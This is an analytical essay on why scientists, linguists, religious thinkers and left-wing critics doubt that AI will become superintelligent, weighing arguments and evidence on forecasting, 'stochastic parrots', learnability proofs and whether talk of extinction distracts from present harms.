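People's accounts of their own minds are a little harder to dismiss than diagnoses of strangers. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes how he set the dangers of advanced AI aside for most of his career. He had done as much as almost anyone to develop the neural networks behind today's systems. In 2019 he read a draft of a book about machines that escape human control, written by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. He understood the argument, but it didn't change how he felt about his work, and he went on "somehow looking the other way".

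He also had ordinary reasons. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he found it hard to feel threatened because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people. This is very close to Turing's explanation that people disbelieve because of their experience with poor machines.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He took some incoherent answers as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. But within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress on reasoning. He had also been working for over two years on a method he thought might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, both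 emotionally and intellectually.

It hurt, he explains, because people want to think of themselves as good and their work as useful, and they brush aside the thought that it might be terribly destructive. This is first-hand evidence of a motive, but mainly a motive for ignoring danger. His belief that human-level AI was remote made the danger easier to ignore, and may have been comfortable for that reason. But most of his colleagues believed the same thing. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. If he had been determined not to believe in capable AI, he would probably have looked no further than the incoherent answers.

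Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, has put more weight on a mistaken estimate of how soon powerful AI would arrive. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him saying he would do the same research again in the same circumstances. He added that superintelligence was coming faster than he had thought and that he wished he had considered safety earlier. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that by April 2025 he expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years.

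Hinton doesn't mention avoiding thoughts of the danger in any of those remarks. That explanation comes from Bengio, who is describing his own experience and guessing about Hinton's in an interview that PauseAI quotes. He asks why neither of them had thought about the danger before, and answers that it is hard on the ego to accept that your life's work might be dangerous, that he hadn't wanted to think about it much, and that others "probably" hadn't either.

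Testimony of this kind also comes only from people who changed their minds. LeCun had the same kind of career to protect, and he still disagrees with the other two about both the dangers and the prospects of today's methods. If pride in their work were enough to determine what researchers believe, the three should agree.

### Misjudging exponential growth

Hinton's mistake about speed may have a simpler cause than fear or pride. People are bad at imagining exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, and the length of task it can manage doubles every 4 months. After 4 months it can do 2-hour tasks. Someone who has seen only that step might expect it to gain another hour every 4 months instead of doubling again.

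| Months from the start | Doubling every 4 months | Straight line through the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

For most of the first year, the two forecasts are so close that the error is hard to notice. After two years, the straight line is too low by a factor of nine. Getting the rate wrong causes an error almost as large, since a task length that doubles every seven months reaches only about 11 hours in the same time. The example assumes that the doubling continues and isn't evidence that it will. Someone who expects it to stop isn't making an arithmetic mistake.

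In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed how badly people can underestimate exponential growth. They showed participants exponential growth as a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to continue the pattern by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. The experiment tested how people extrapolate a curve, so it doesn't show how much of anyone's doubt about AI comes from this error.

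In Big Think, Rosenberg cites a survey from late 2019 and early 2020 in which computer scientists forecast when AI would write short, readable code for simple algorithms such as Quicksort, a standard sorting method. They gave a 75 percent chance that it would happen by 2033. AI did it many years sooner, and in 2025 GPT-5 solved every problem at the world finals of a university programming contest. The computer scientists clearly underestimated AI, but the survey doesn't show why. They may have assumed that progress would be linear, generalised from the weak systems of 2019 or failed to foresee how well larger models would work.

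The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a rough way to separate these. When the survey opened in April 2026, AI could do 1.5-hour tasks, and superforecasters expected it to do 3.5-hour tasks by December. A straight line through those two points reaches eight hours in the middle of 2028, the year they gave, so their answers look much as if they had assumed linear progress. The experts' answers imply slower progress than a straight line, and the public's imply slower progress still.

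We can't tell from the medians of separate questions how any one person reasoned. But someone whose only mistake is to treat a curve as a straight line should not forecast slower progress than the line predicts. Many of the experts must have either expected progress to slow down or never compared their two answers.

### Little contact with the best systems, and no memory of the worst

Someone who has only used a free chatbot from 2023 may doubt AI because they have not seen what stronger models can do, just as Turing's contemporaries doubted machines because they had only seen limited ones. In VentureBeat, Rosenberg blames the mixed reviews of GPT-5 on casual users who judged it by its surface flaws. In Persuasion, Mounk assumes much the same about writers who call chatbots incompetent. If Rosenberg and Mounk are right, people who spend time with the strongest models should doubt AI less.

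The survey by Coelho and colleagues gives this only slight support. People who used AI more had somewhat more positive attitudes to it, with a correlation of 0.23 (1 would be a perfect match). But use had no significant correlation with fear of the singularity or feelings about it. The weak link could also run the other way, because people who like AI have more reason to use it.

Some critics avoid using AI on purpose. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who is enthusiastic about AI, has urged critics to test it on the hardest tasks they can before they dismiss it. Emily Bender refuses because, she says, it isn't her job to do the companies' testing for them. She also rejects the suggestion that critics are afraid or uninformed, and says her knowledge of how the technology works equips her to judge it. In her case, opposition to AI explains the refusal to test it. A survey that found that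 doubters rarely use AI would therefore not show that using it more would change their minds.

Bengio is the best example of someone whose mind was changed by using AI, since a month or two with ChatGPT persuaded him when Russell's book had not. But he knew far more about AI than most users do, including how bad earlier systems had been. People without that knowledge may not notice the improvement at all.

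A man who grew up with films in which computers hold conversations, and who has had a phone that answers questions for years, might have said in 2019 that a computer could probably write a school essay. When ChatGPT wrote one in 2022, it would therefore not have seemed new to him. He might also be puzzled that computer scientists in 2019 thought it would take years for AI to write a simple sorting program, because he supposed that computers already wrote their own programs.

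This missing baseline would produce a different kind of doubt from that of Karl, the neighbour who explains away every success. The man may think today's AI is competent, but he believes computers have always been about this good, so when someone tells him AI is improving quickly, he has no experience of the improvement. This explanation is plausible but still conjecture. Researchers could test it by asking people what computers could do in 2019 and checking whether those who overestimate the computers also expect slower progress.

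### Which causes have direct evidence?

Of the proposed causes, only the threat to human distinctiveness has been tested in large experiments that used AI itself, but those experiments measured what people think is essential to being human. Kunda's work on unwelcome evidence and Wagenaar and Sagaria's work on exponential growth establish real habits of mind, but it is still an inference that these habits explain doubts about AI. The evidence for lack of contact is a weak correlation and Bengio's story. There is no direct evidence for the collective grief Rosenberg proposes.

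A small change to Santoro and Monin's experiment would test Turing's objection. Two groups could read the same facts about what AI can do, along with either a frightening or a reassuring account of the consequences. Both would then estimate what AI can do now and what it will be able to do in ten years. If dread causes disbelief, the frightened readers should give lower estimates. If they give higher ones, fear makes AI seem more powerful, which is the opposite of what Turing suggested.

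## Does predicting the next word limit how capable AI can become?

Many people who doubt AI argue that a language model can't become very powerful because it only predicts the next word and so doesn't understand what it writes. *Climbing towards NLU*, by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), gives the most careful version of the claim that such a model lacks understanding. The paper won an award at that year's main conference on computational linguistics.

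### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller separate form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as letters on a page. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, which has to be about something outside language. For example, if a guest says "It's cold in here", the intent may be to get someone to close the window. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from text alone can't learn the intents behind them.

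They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how B will reply to A.

Then the octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because many similar exchanges have passed through the cable. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B has often praised A's ideas, so it sends praise and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't give her an answer that would work with real sticks against a real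 bear.

The octopus story is at first about what the octopus understands, but the bear's arrival adds a testable prediction about what a system trained on text will fail to do. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points out that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. Researchers also asked an early version of GPT-4, apparently trained only on text, to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, with the laptop on top.

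A defender could reply that the model was reusing what people had written about eggs and laptops. It may have been, although few people are likely to have written about this particular pile, and secondhand advice would have helped A just as much. The story also makes the octopus's task harder than a language model's. As Gyges notes, an octopus might hear a few thousand telegrams in its short life, whereas a model's training text covers almost everything people write about, including bears.

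The argument about meaning is harder to test because it follows from the definition. If meaning requires something outside language, text alone can't provide it, whatever a model does. Gyges objects that other theories define meaning at least partly by how people use words, and text is full of evidence about that. People also learn most of what they know about abstract algebra or habeas corpus from words. These points don't refute Bender and Koller, but only someone who accepts their theory of meaning has to accept their conclusion.

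### What "stochastic parrot" claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. They were mainly worried about the harms of ever larger models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Gyges thinks this should have been two papers, because those concerns don't depend on the claims about meaning. Some harms even require a capable model. For example, schools will only be flooded with machine-written essays if the essays are good enough to hand in.

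Bender still holds much the same view of how the models work. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she compares them to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules and could answer "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender grants that today's models are more complex, but says that fundamentally they too manipulate only linguistic form. She argues that readers have to imagine a mind behind any text to make sense of it, and that they do this by reflex even when there isn't one.

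In December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. Bender reads this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his claim to be building AI. She also suggests that when a model seems to reason in tests, it is reproducing patterns in words that the testers interpret as reasoning.

This is a good explanation of why people overestimate a chatbot that comforts them, but it works less well for software. If a model writes a program that runs correctly, the result doesn't depend on anyone imagining that the model has a mind.

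### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument from word prediction to weakness has five steps:

1. A language model learns only form.
2. Nothing can learn meaning from form alone.
3. So a language model doesn't understand what it writes.
4. Nothing can do very difficult and important work without understanding.
5. So a language model will never do such work.

People who use the argument rarely state the fourth step. Mounk complains about this omission when he says that writers call AI a stochastic parrot without arguing that a parrot can't do the job. The fourth step is false as a general rule, because chess programs beat the world champion without understanding that chess is a game.

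Someone might answer that chess is narrow and that running a company or a laboratory requires real understanding. But "understanding" can mean two things. If it means being able to use information correctly in new situations, the fourth step is very plausible, but the third becomes a claim about performance, which only tests can settle. If it means having the right connection to the world outside language, or an inner experience of meaning, the third step may well be true, but nobody has shown that difficult work requires that kind of understanding. The argument seems strong when "understanding" switches from the second meaning in step three to the first in step four.

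Bender and Koller assert the missing premise themselves to some extent. Their octopus fails to help A because it doesn't know what her words refer to. Bender's 2026 article goes further and concludes that none of the technologies sold as AI lives up to what its promoters say AI is or soon will be. But she relies mostly on the weakness of benchmarks and on documented failures, and one of her main sources on failures is a survey from 2022, which is too old to be much evidence about current models.

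Popular writers more openly infer that AI's capabilities are limited because it lacks understanding. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), he has since promoted that article as an answer to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. But a machine can take someone's job whether or not it has an inner life, as Rosenberg said of artists.

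### What training adds to prediction

The first step of the argument has also become less accurate, because developers no longer stop at training models to predict text. An article in The Argument illustrates this with GPT-2, an early model trained only to predict text. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned "under fire". In ordinary text, more words about the person often follow a phrase like that, rather than an answer. Current chatbots answer the question because developers train them further to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that have scored well. The comparison exaggerates the effect of this extra training, since GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards.

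A reader of the article called it aggressively ignorant. He said that language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every stage, that further training only shifts the predictions, and that nearly all the information in a model comes from the first stage. He is right about how the text comes out. But that puts no limit on how good the text can be. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

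$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This is true of text from any source. If a superintelligence wrote a physics textbook, someone could describe its writing with the same formula. Any limit must therefore come from what the network can learn and how much computation it can do, and not from the fact that it produces one word at a time. (Yann LeCun's objection that small errors accumulate as the text gets longer is about reliability, and doesn't depend on meaning.)

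Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so a system trained to predict human writing isn't necessarily limited to the abilities of the humans who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligence, gave the example in 2023 of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The page's author only had to multiply the primes. To predict them, a model would have to find them from the large number alone, which is far harder. The example doesn't show that a model would ever learn to do this, and for very large numbers it almost certainly wouldn't.

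Reinforcement learning makes a model's output depend even less on human writing. Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem, runs each of its attempts and rewards those that pass the tests. The model becomes more likely to write code that passes, even if no programmer would have written it that way.

Bender and Koller themselves allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data connected language to something else, for example by pairing computer code with tests of what it does. Gyges argues that models since GPT-4 meet this standard, because developers train them on images as well as text and score them by running their code and checking their proofs. If so, a defender of the phrase "stochastic parrot" must either apply it only to pure text predictors, which are no longer the strongest systems, or find a new argument for applying it to current models.

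Gyges goes too far in saying that any model trained this way has access to meaning. Passing a test connects code to what it does, but it doesn't connect the word "grief" to anything. Bender and Koller could reasonably say that the models have grounding in some areas and not in others. But the areas where they have it include programming and mathematics, which matter most if AI is to help build better AI.

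### What researchers find inside the models

If a model only stitched words together haphazardly, its internal workings should show little trace of the things the words describe. Researchers can now partly check this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that corresponded to Texas, although the prompt never named the state. When they replaced this activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The experiment is persuasive because they changed one part of the process and got the answer they had predicted.

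Lindsey and colleagues also found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen the rhyme before it began the second line. So a system that produces one word at a time can still plan ahead. But the evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and the researchers said their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Gyges relies on a different finding. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained only on text with networks trained only on images, and found that the larger and better the networks were, the more similarly they organised information. Two things that are close together in one network are more likely to be close together in the other. This would be surprising if text contained nothing about the world. Gyges treats it as proof that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality,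 but the match was weak. The best score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot or a little.

Other experiments show that a model can predict a pattern well without learning what causes it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits of planets, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. Instead, its answers implied a nonsensical law that changed with each sample of solar systems. Someone who relied on that network would get good forecasts of familiar orbits but could get bad answers to other questions about the planets.

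These results rule out "haphazardly" as a description of current models. They don't show that a model has communicative intents, so they don't refute Bender and Koller's definition. They also don't show how powerful AI will become, because a model may have accurate internal representations of geography and rhyme but poor ones of the situations in which someone wants to use it.

### Is human-like AI mathematically out of reach?

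Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that nobody can, in practice, build human-like AI by training it on data about people. They call any system built in the next few decades a "decoy" because they think it is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

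They grant their opponents a great deal. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They also imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any machine-learning method that anyone will ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, where each example is a situation $s$ paired with something a person might do in it. From these she has to find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed length, that does well enough on situations drawn from $\mathcal{D}$:

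$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation $s$, and $n$ measures how long a description of the situation can be. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them are human-like, guessing works 5 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat random guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

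Van Rooij and colleagues say this is intractable, meaning that the time required soon becomes impossibly long as $n$ grows. They prove it by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another one already known to be hard. In the hard problem, you are given strings of ones and zeros, each labeled one or zero. Either some short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these strings. If it found a program that beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it didn't, the second would. Since it is believed that no fast method exists for the hard problem, they conclude that she can't have a fast learning method either.

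*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. $\mathcal{D}$ is introduced as a description of what people do, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including distributions over strings that have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no method can learn.

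The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. People write mostly grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves. A learning method that suits this structure can succeed even though no method succeeds on everything. Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would show that nobody can train a computer to label those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

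Guerzhoy thinks anyone who wants to repair the proof must define human-like behaviour precisely and explain why no learning method could suit it. The definition matters because people sometimes follow procedures that are practically impossible to learn from examples. A spy who encrypts messages with a secret, random key, for instance, produces text that no outsider can predict. It would be odd to deny that an AI is human-like just because it can't guess the key, since no other human can guess it either. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI infeasible, not that it is feasible.

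Even if the repair succeeded, the fourth step of the earlier argument would still be unsupported. Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether a machine can learn to behave like a person from examples of what people do. A machine that designs drugs or breaks into computers doesn't have to behave like a person, and it can learn from whether its attempts succeed.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer. Unlike van Rooij and colleagues, they don't accept that a computer could reproduce the mind even in principle. Their opponents argue that a computer can simulate any physical system, but Landgrebe and Smith dispute this.

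Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising test scores, because some tests are badly made and some answers have leaked into the training data. That criticism is fair for many benchmarks, but it can't explain the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new. Their main argument also sets an unnecessarily high standard. Nobody can model every detail of a human being, but an AI system wouldn't need such a model to do a person's job.

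### Religious human exceptionalism

Some people believe God made humans different from machines in a way that no discovery about training could change. Turing answered this view, which he called the theological objection, in 1950. It holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to people but not to machines. Turing replied that this limits what God can do, because if God can give a soul to a child, he can also give one to a machine. The engineers who built the machine would, in Turing's view, only be providing somewhere for the soul to live.

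Mind Matters is the clearest current example of a publication with this outlook. The centre that runs it, part of the Discovery Institute, asks readers for support by citing the "enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Richard Stevens, who defended AI's critics there against the charge of denialism, has also written that the code in living things is evidence of intelligent design. But his defence doesn't rely on either idea, and a secular critic could have written it. The Discovery Institute is conservative, so belief in human distinctiveness isn't confined to the left.

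The religious and secular versions differ most in what could change a believer's mind. Bender and Koller say what a text-only system lacks and what kind of data might supply it, so a change in training counts as evidence under their own theory. If machines lack a soul, better training won't supply one, but this limits their capability only if some kinds of work require a soul. Robert Marks, who directs the centre behind Mind Matters, claims something like this. In *Non-Computable You* (2022), he argues that no algorithm can be truly creative or understand anything. The claim about creativity can be tested if he says in advance what a machine would have to produce to prove him wrong.

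## Why do parts of the left see superintelligence as a distraction or a sales pitch?

On the left, doubt about superintelligence usually starts with political questions, rather than beliefs about God or the soul. The doubters ask who owns AI and who gains when the public believes it will soon be all-powerful. Many also want to defend human qualities they value, such as judgement and care, against companies that would rather not pay for them. This outlook is progressive humanism. Emily Bender is a prominent proponent, but the political argument doesn't depend on her claims about meaning.

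### Who gains from the story

The argument starts with who owns AI. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes AI as fundamentally about the concentration of power in a few large companies. It notes that the established giants back even the newcomers that seemed likely to disrupt the market. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

If a few companies hold the power, their predictions of superintelligence look like advertising. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, take this view in *The AI Con* (2025), where they call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". According to the Indian news site Scroll.in, they answer "LOL" to the question of whether AI will replace all our jobs, and "definitely not" to whether computers are about to become better than humans at everything.

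Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, says AI companies promise investors an AI that can do your job. Your boss would fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. He made this argument in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a speech at the University of Washington in December 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. Doctorow thinks the promise has drawn hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry, but he doesn't believe the companies can keep it, because he regards AI as a program that guesses words. In his title, a reverse centaur is a person who has to help a machine instead of being helped by it, for instance by searching its code for mistakes that look just like good code.

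James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms governments could act on now and makes the executives who give the warnings look indispensable. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and poorly paid workers, mostly in the Global South, who view child abuse and other horrors so that AI can learn to filter them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender made much the same argument to the BBC. Some on the left call warnings of extinction "criti-hype", meaning alarm that helps the industry by exaggerating how powerful its products are.

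O'Sullivan also thinks the companies manufacture a sense of inevitability. When executives say nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean that nobody can stop *them*. He is right that AI doesn't build itself and that people decide what to fund, but his evidence is weaker. He says that for decades experts have promised human-level AI in five to 20 years, which is near enough to attract investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. But in AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance did not stay the same distance away. It was 45 years off in 2016 and only about 18 years off in the latest round.

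O'Sullivan compares the early theorists of superintelligence to medieval theologians, brilliant but out of touch with how AI was actually developing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 defence of taking the risk seriously, quotes critics in the Washington Post who said such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison was fairest when nobody had a machine to test, though O'Sullivan allows that even then the theorists clarified questions about control that later proved useful. It is little help in judging whether they were right, since plenty of people also described the real threat of nuclear war in the language of Revelation.

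The science writer Philip Ball applied these arguments to the scare of September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said its staff believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best. He thinks the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. But Coxon was leaving the industry, and Geoffrey Hinton, who gives similar warnings, left Google so that he could speak more freely, so neither seems likely to be promoting it. Ball answers that the industry has cultivated its myth so successfully that it now believes it. That may be true, but then he counts both sincere and insincere warnings as support for his theory, and he needs other evidence to show that the warnings are false. He says the real counter-argument is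 about framing, not probabilities, which leaves open how likely extinction is.

None of these arguments shows that AI will stay weak. O'Sullivan proposes giving workers a say in how algorithms manage them and making developers demonstrate safety before release, among other measures, and he says these proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Someone could accept his whole analysis of corporate power and still expect superintelligence, and would then have more reason to fear the companies than O'Sullivan does.

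### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction claim is the easiest of these to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would not differ between groups. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

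The table compares people who read headlines about existential risk with the control group. If the headlines distracted them, the last three rows should be negative.

| Change in rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
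| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative figure, a fall of 0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Several of the small increases were also too uncertain to mean much. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased algorithms.

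But it doesn't test everything O'Sullivan means. A person can worry about both dangers and still have only one evening a week for campaigning, and a minister's staff and a foundation's budget are limited too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between concern and resources, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

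O'Sullivan offers some evidence about governments' priorities. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strictest duties on the developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. These examples show where governments put some of their effort, but not that they would otherwise have spent it on warehouse workers. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its clauses on labour and those on dangerous models.

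### The charge that the left stopped engaging

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to think seriously about AI. He relied heavily on four left-wing magazines as evidence. The Nation compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about two plus three. The New Republic said chatbots predict the next word and can't think. The New York Review of Books called them plagiarists that rearrange fragments of old text, and n+1 said they had "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgement or intelligence.

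Kagan-Kans sees the same mistake in all four that conservatives once made about the climate. He says people in both cases take a description of how something works as proof that its effect is small. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to matter until you learn how the gas absorbs heat. Saying that AI "only predicts the next word" makes it sound similarly unimportant.

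The analogy is good, but four quotations are thin evidence about a whole movement. He doesn't say how he chose them or what else the magazines published. They mostly describe what AI is rather than what it will be able to do, although n+1 also predicted that progress would stall. The four magazines don't include Jacobin, the best-known socialist magazine in America, which had already published a cover story on the risk of extinction. But according to *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, that story included a complaint that the left by and large wasn't engaging with the issue.

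He explains the left's attitude by arguing that left-wing writers take their view of AI from universities, which have lost their optimists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately gone to companies, partly because only companies can afford enough computing power. Peer review is also slow, so an academic paper may describe models a generation or two old. Companies therefore end up too optimistic and universities too sceptical, and people who trust only professors hear one side. In interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, academics did doubt explosive growth more than company researchers, though this doesn't show which group is nearer the truth.

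Kagan-Kans also grants that the left has reasons for suspicion. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, reminded him that the technology industry spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, which Bruenig considers useless for production. Ó hÉigeartaigh said newcomers notice that executives are building technology they warn might destroy the world. It's reasonable to trust such people less and look for evidence they don't control, but their record doesn't justify assuming the opposite of whatever they say.

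### Can a machine that does the job badly still take it?

Kagan-Kans's sharpest complaint is that the left believes both that bosses want to replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. He calls the resulting picture "practically Cubist".

The two beliefs are compatible, because the person who decides to replace a worker is not always the person who suffers when the replacement is bad. Suppose a phone company pays 100 people $40,000 each to answer customers' calls, a total of $4 million a year. A chatbot costs $500,000, but it is much worse at the job, and the company loses another $1.5 million when frustrated customers leave. The company still saves $2 million, while 100 people lose their jobs to a machine that can't do them and the remaining customers waste hours trying to get help.

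Employers may be able to use AI against workers without fully replacing them. In Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), Hanna says companies use AI to justify layoffs and then hire people back as gig workers, on worse terms. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers disrupted by AI, describes bosses using it as leverage. The threat of replacement can hold wages down even if the AI couldn't do the job, as long as workers believe it could. AI companies encourage this belief. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) mentions advertisements in San Francisco urging employers to stop hiring humans.

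Bender and Hanna say AI won't take your job but will make it worse, and those two claims are consistent. Doctorow says bosses are firing productive workers en masse and replacing them with "janky AI," but he expects the AI to disappear when the bubble bursts, and most of the workers to be impossible to find and rehire by then. In his account, bosses are making a bad decision with lasting consequences, as many have before.

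Saying that AI is nearly worthless does conflict with saying that it will permanently replace workers throughout the economy. In the example, the chatbot stops paying for itself once lost customers cost the company more than $3.5 million. A company with strong competitors would reach that point sooner than a monopoly. In some kinds of work, employers also have more trouble pushing failures onto others. If an AI writes payroll software that doesn't run, the employer finds out by payday. So the bad-substitute theory best explains job losses where quality is hard to see or customers have nowhere else to go, and it can't easily explain losses that last for years in competitive businesses whose products stay just as good.

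For the same reason, layoffs by themselves can't settle the argument. The journalist Jesse Singal points to a wave of them at software companies as a sign of what AI can do, but he gives better evidence from his own work in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*. Claude made him a slide presentation and a simple application that he would otherwise have paid someone or begged a friend to make, and he judged the results himself. One user's experience is limited evidence, but it is the right kind, because he would have had to use the results if they had been bad.

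Kagan-Kans could also argue, more persuasively than he does, that the critics' theory applies only to AI at a certain level of quality, and that this level changes. Critics who have prepared only for AI that replaces workers badly will have less to say to those workers once AI can do their jobs well.

### What the left replied

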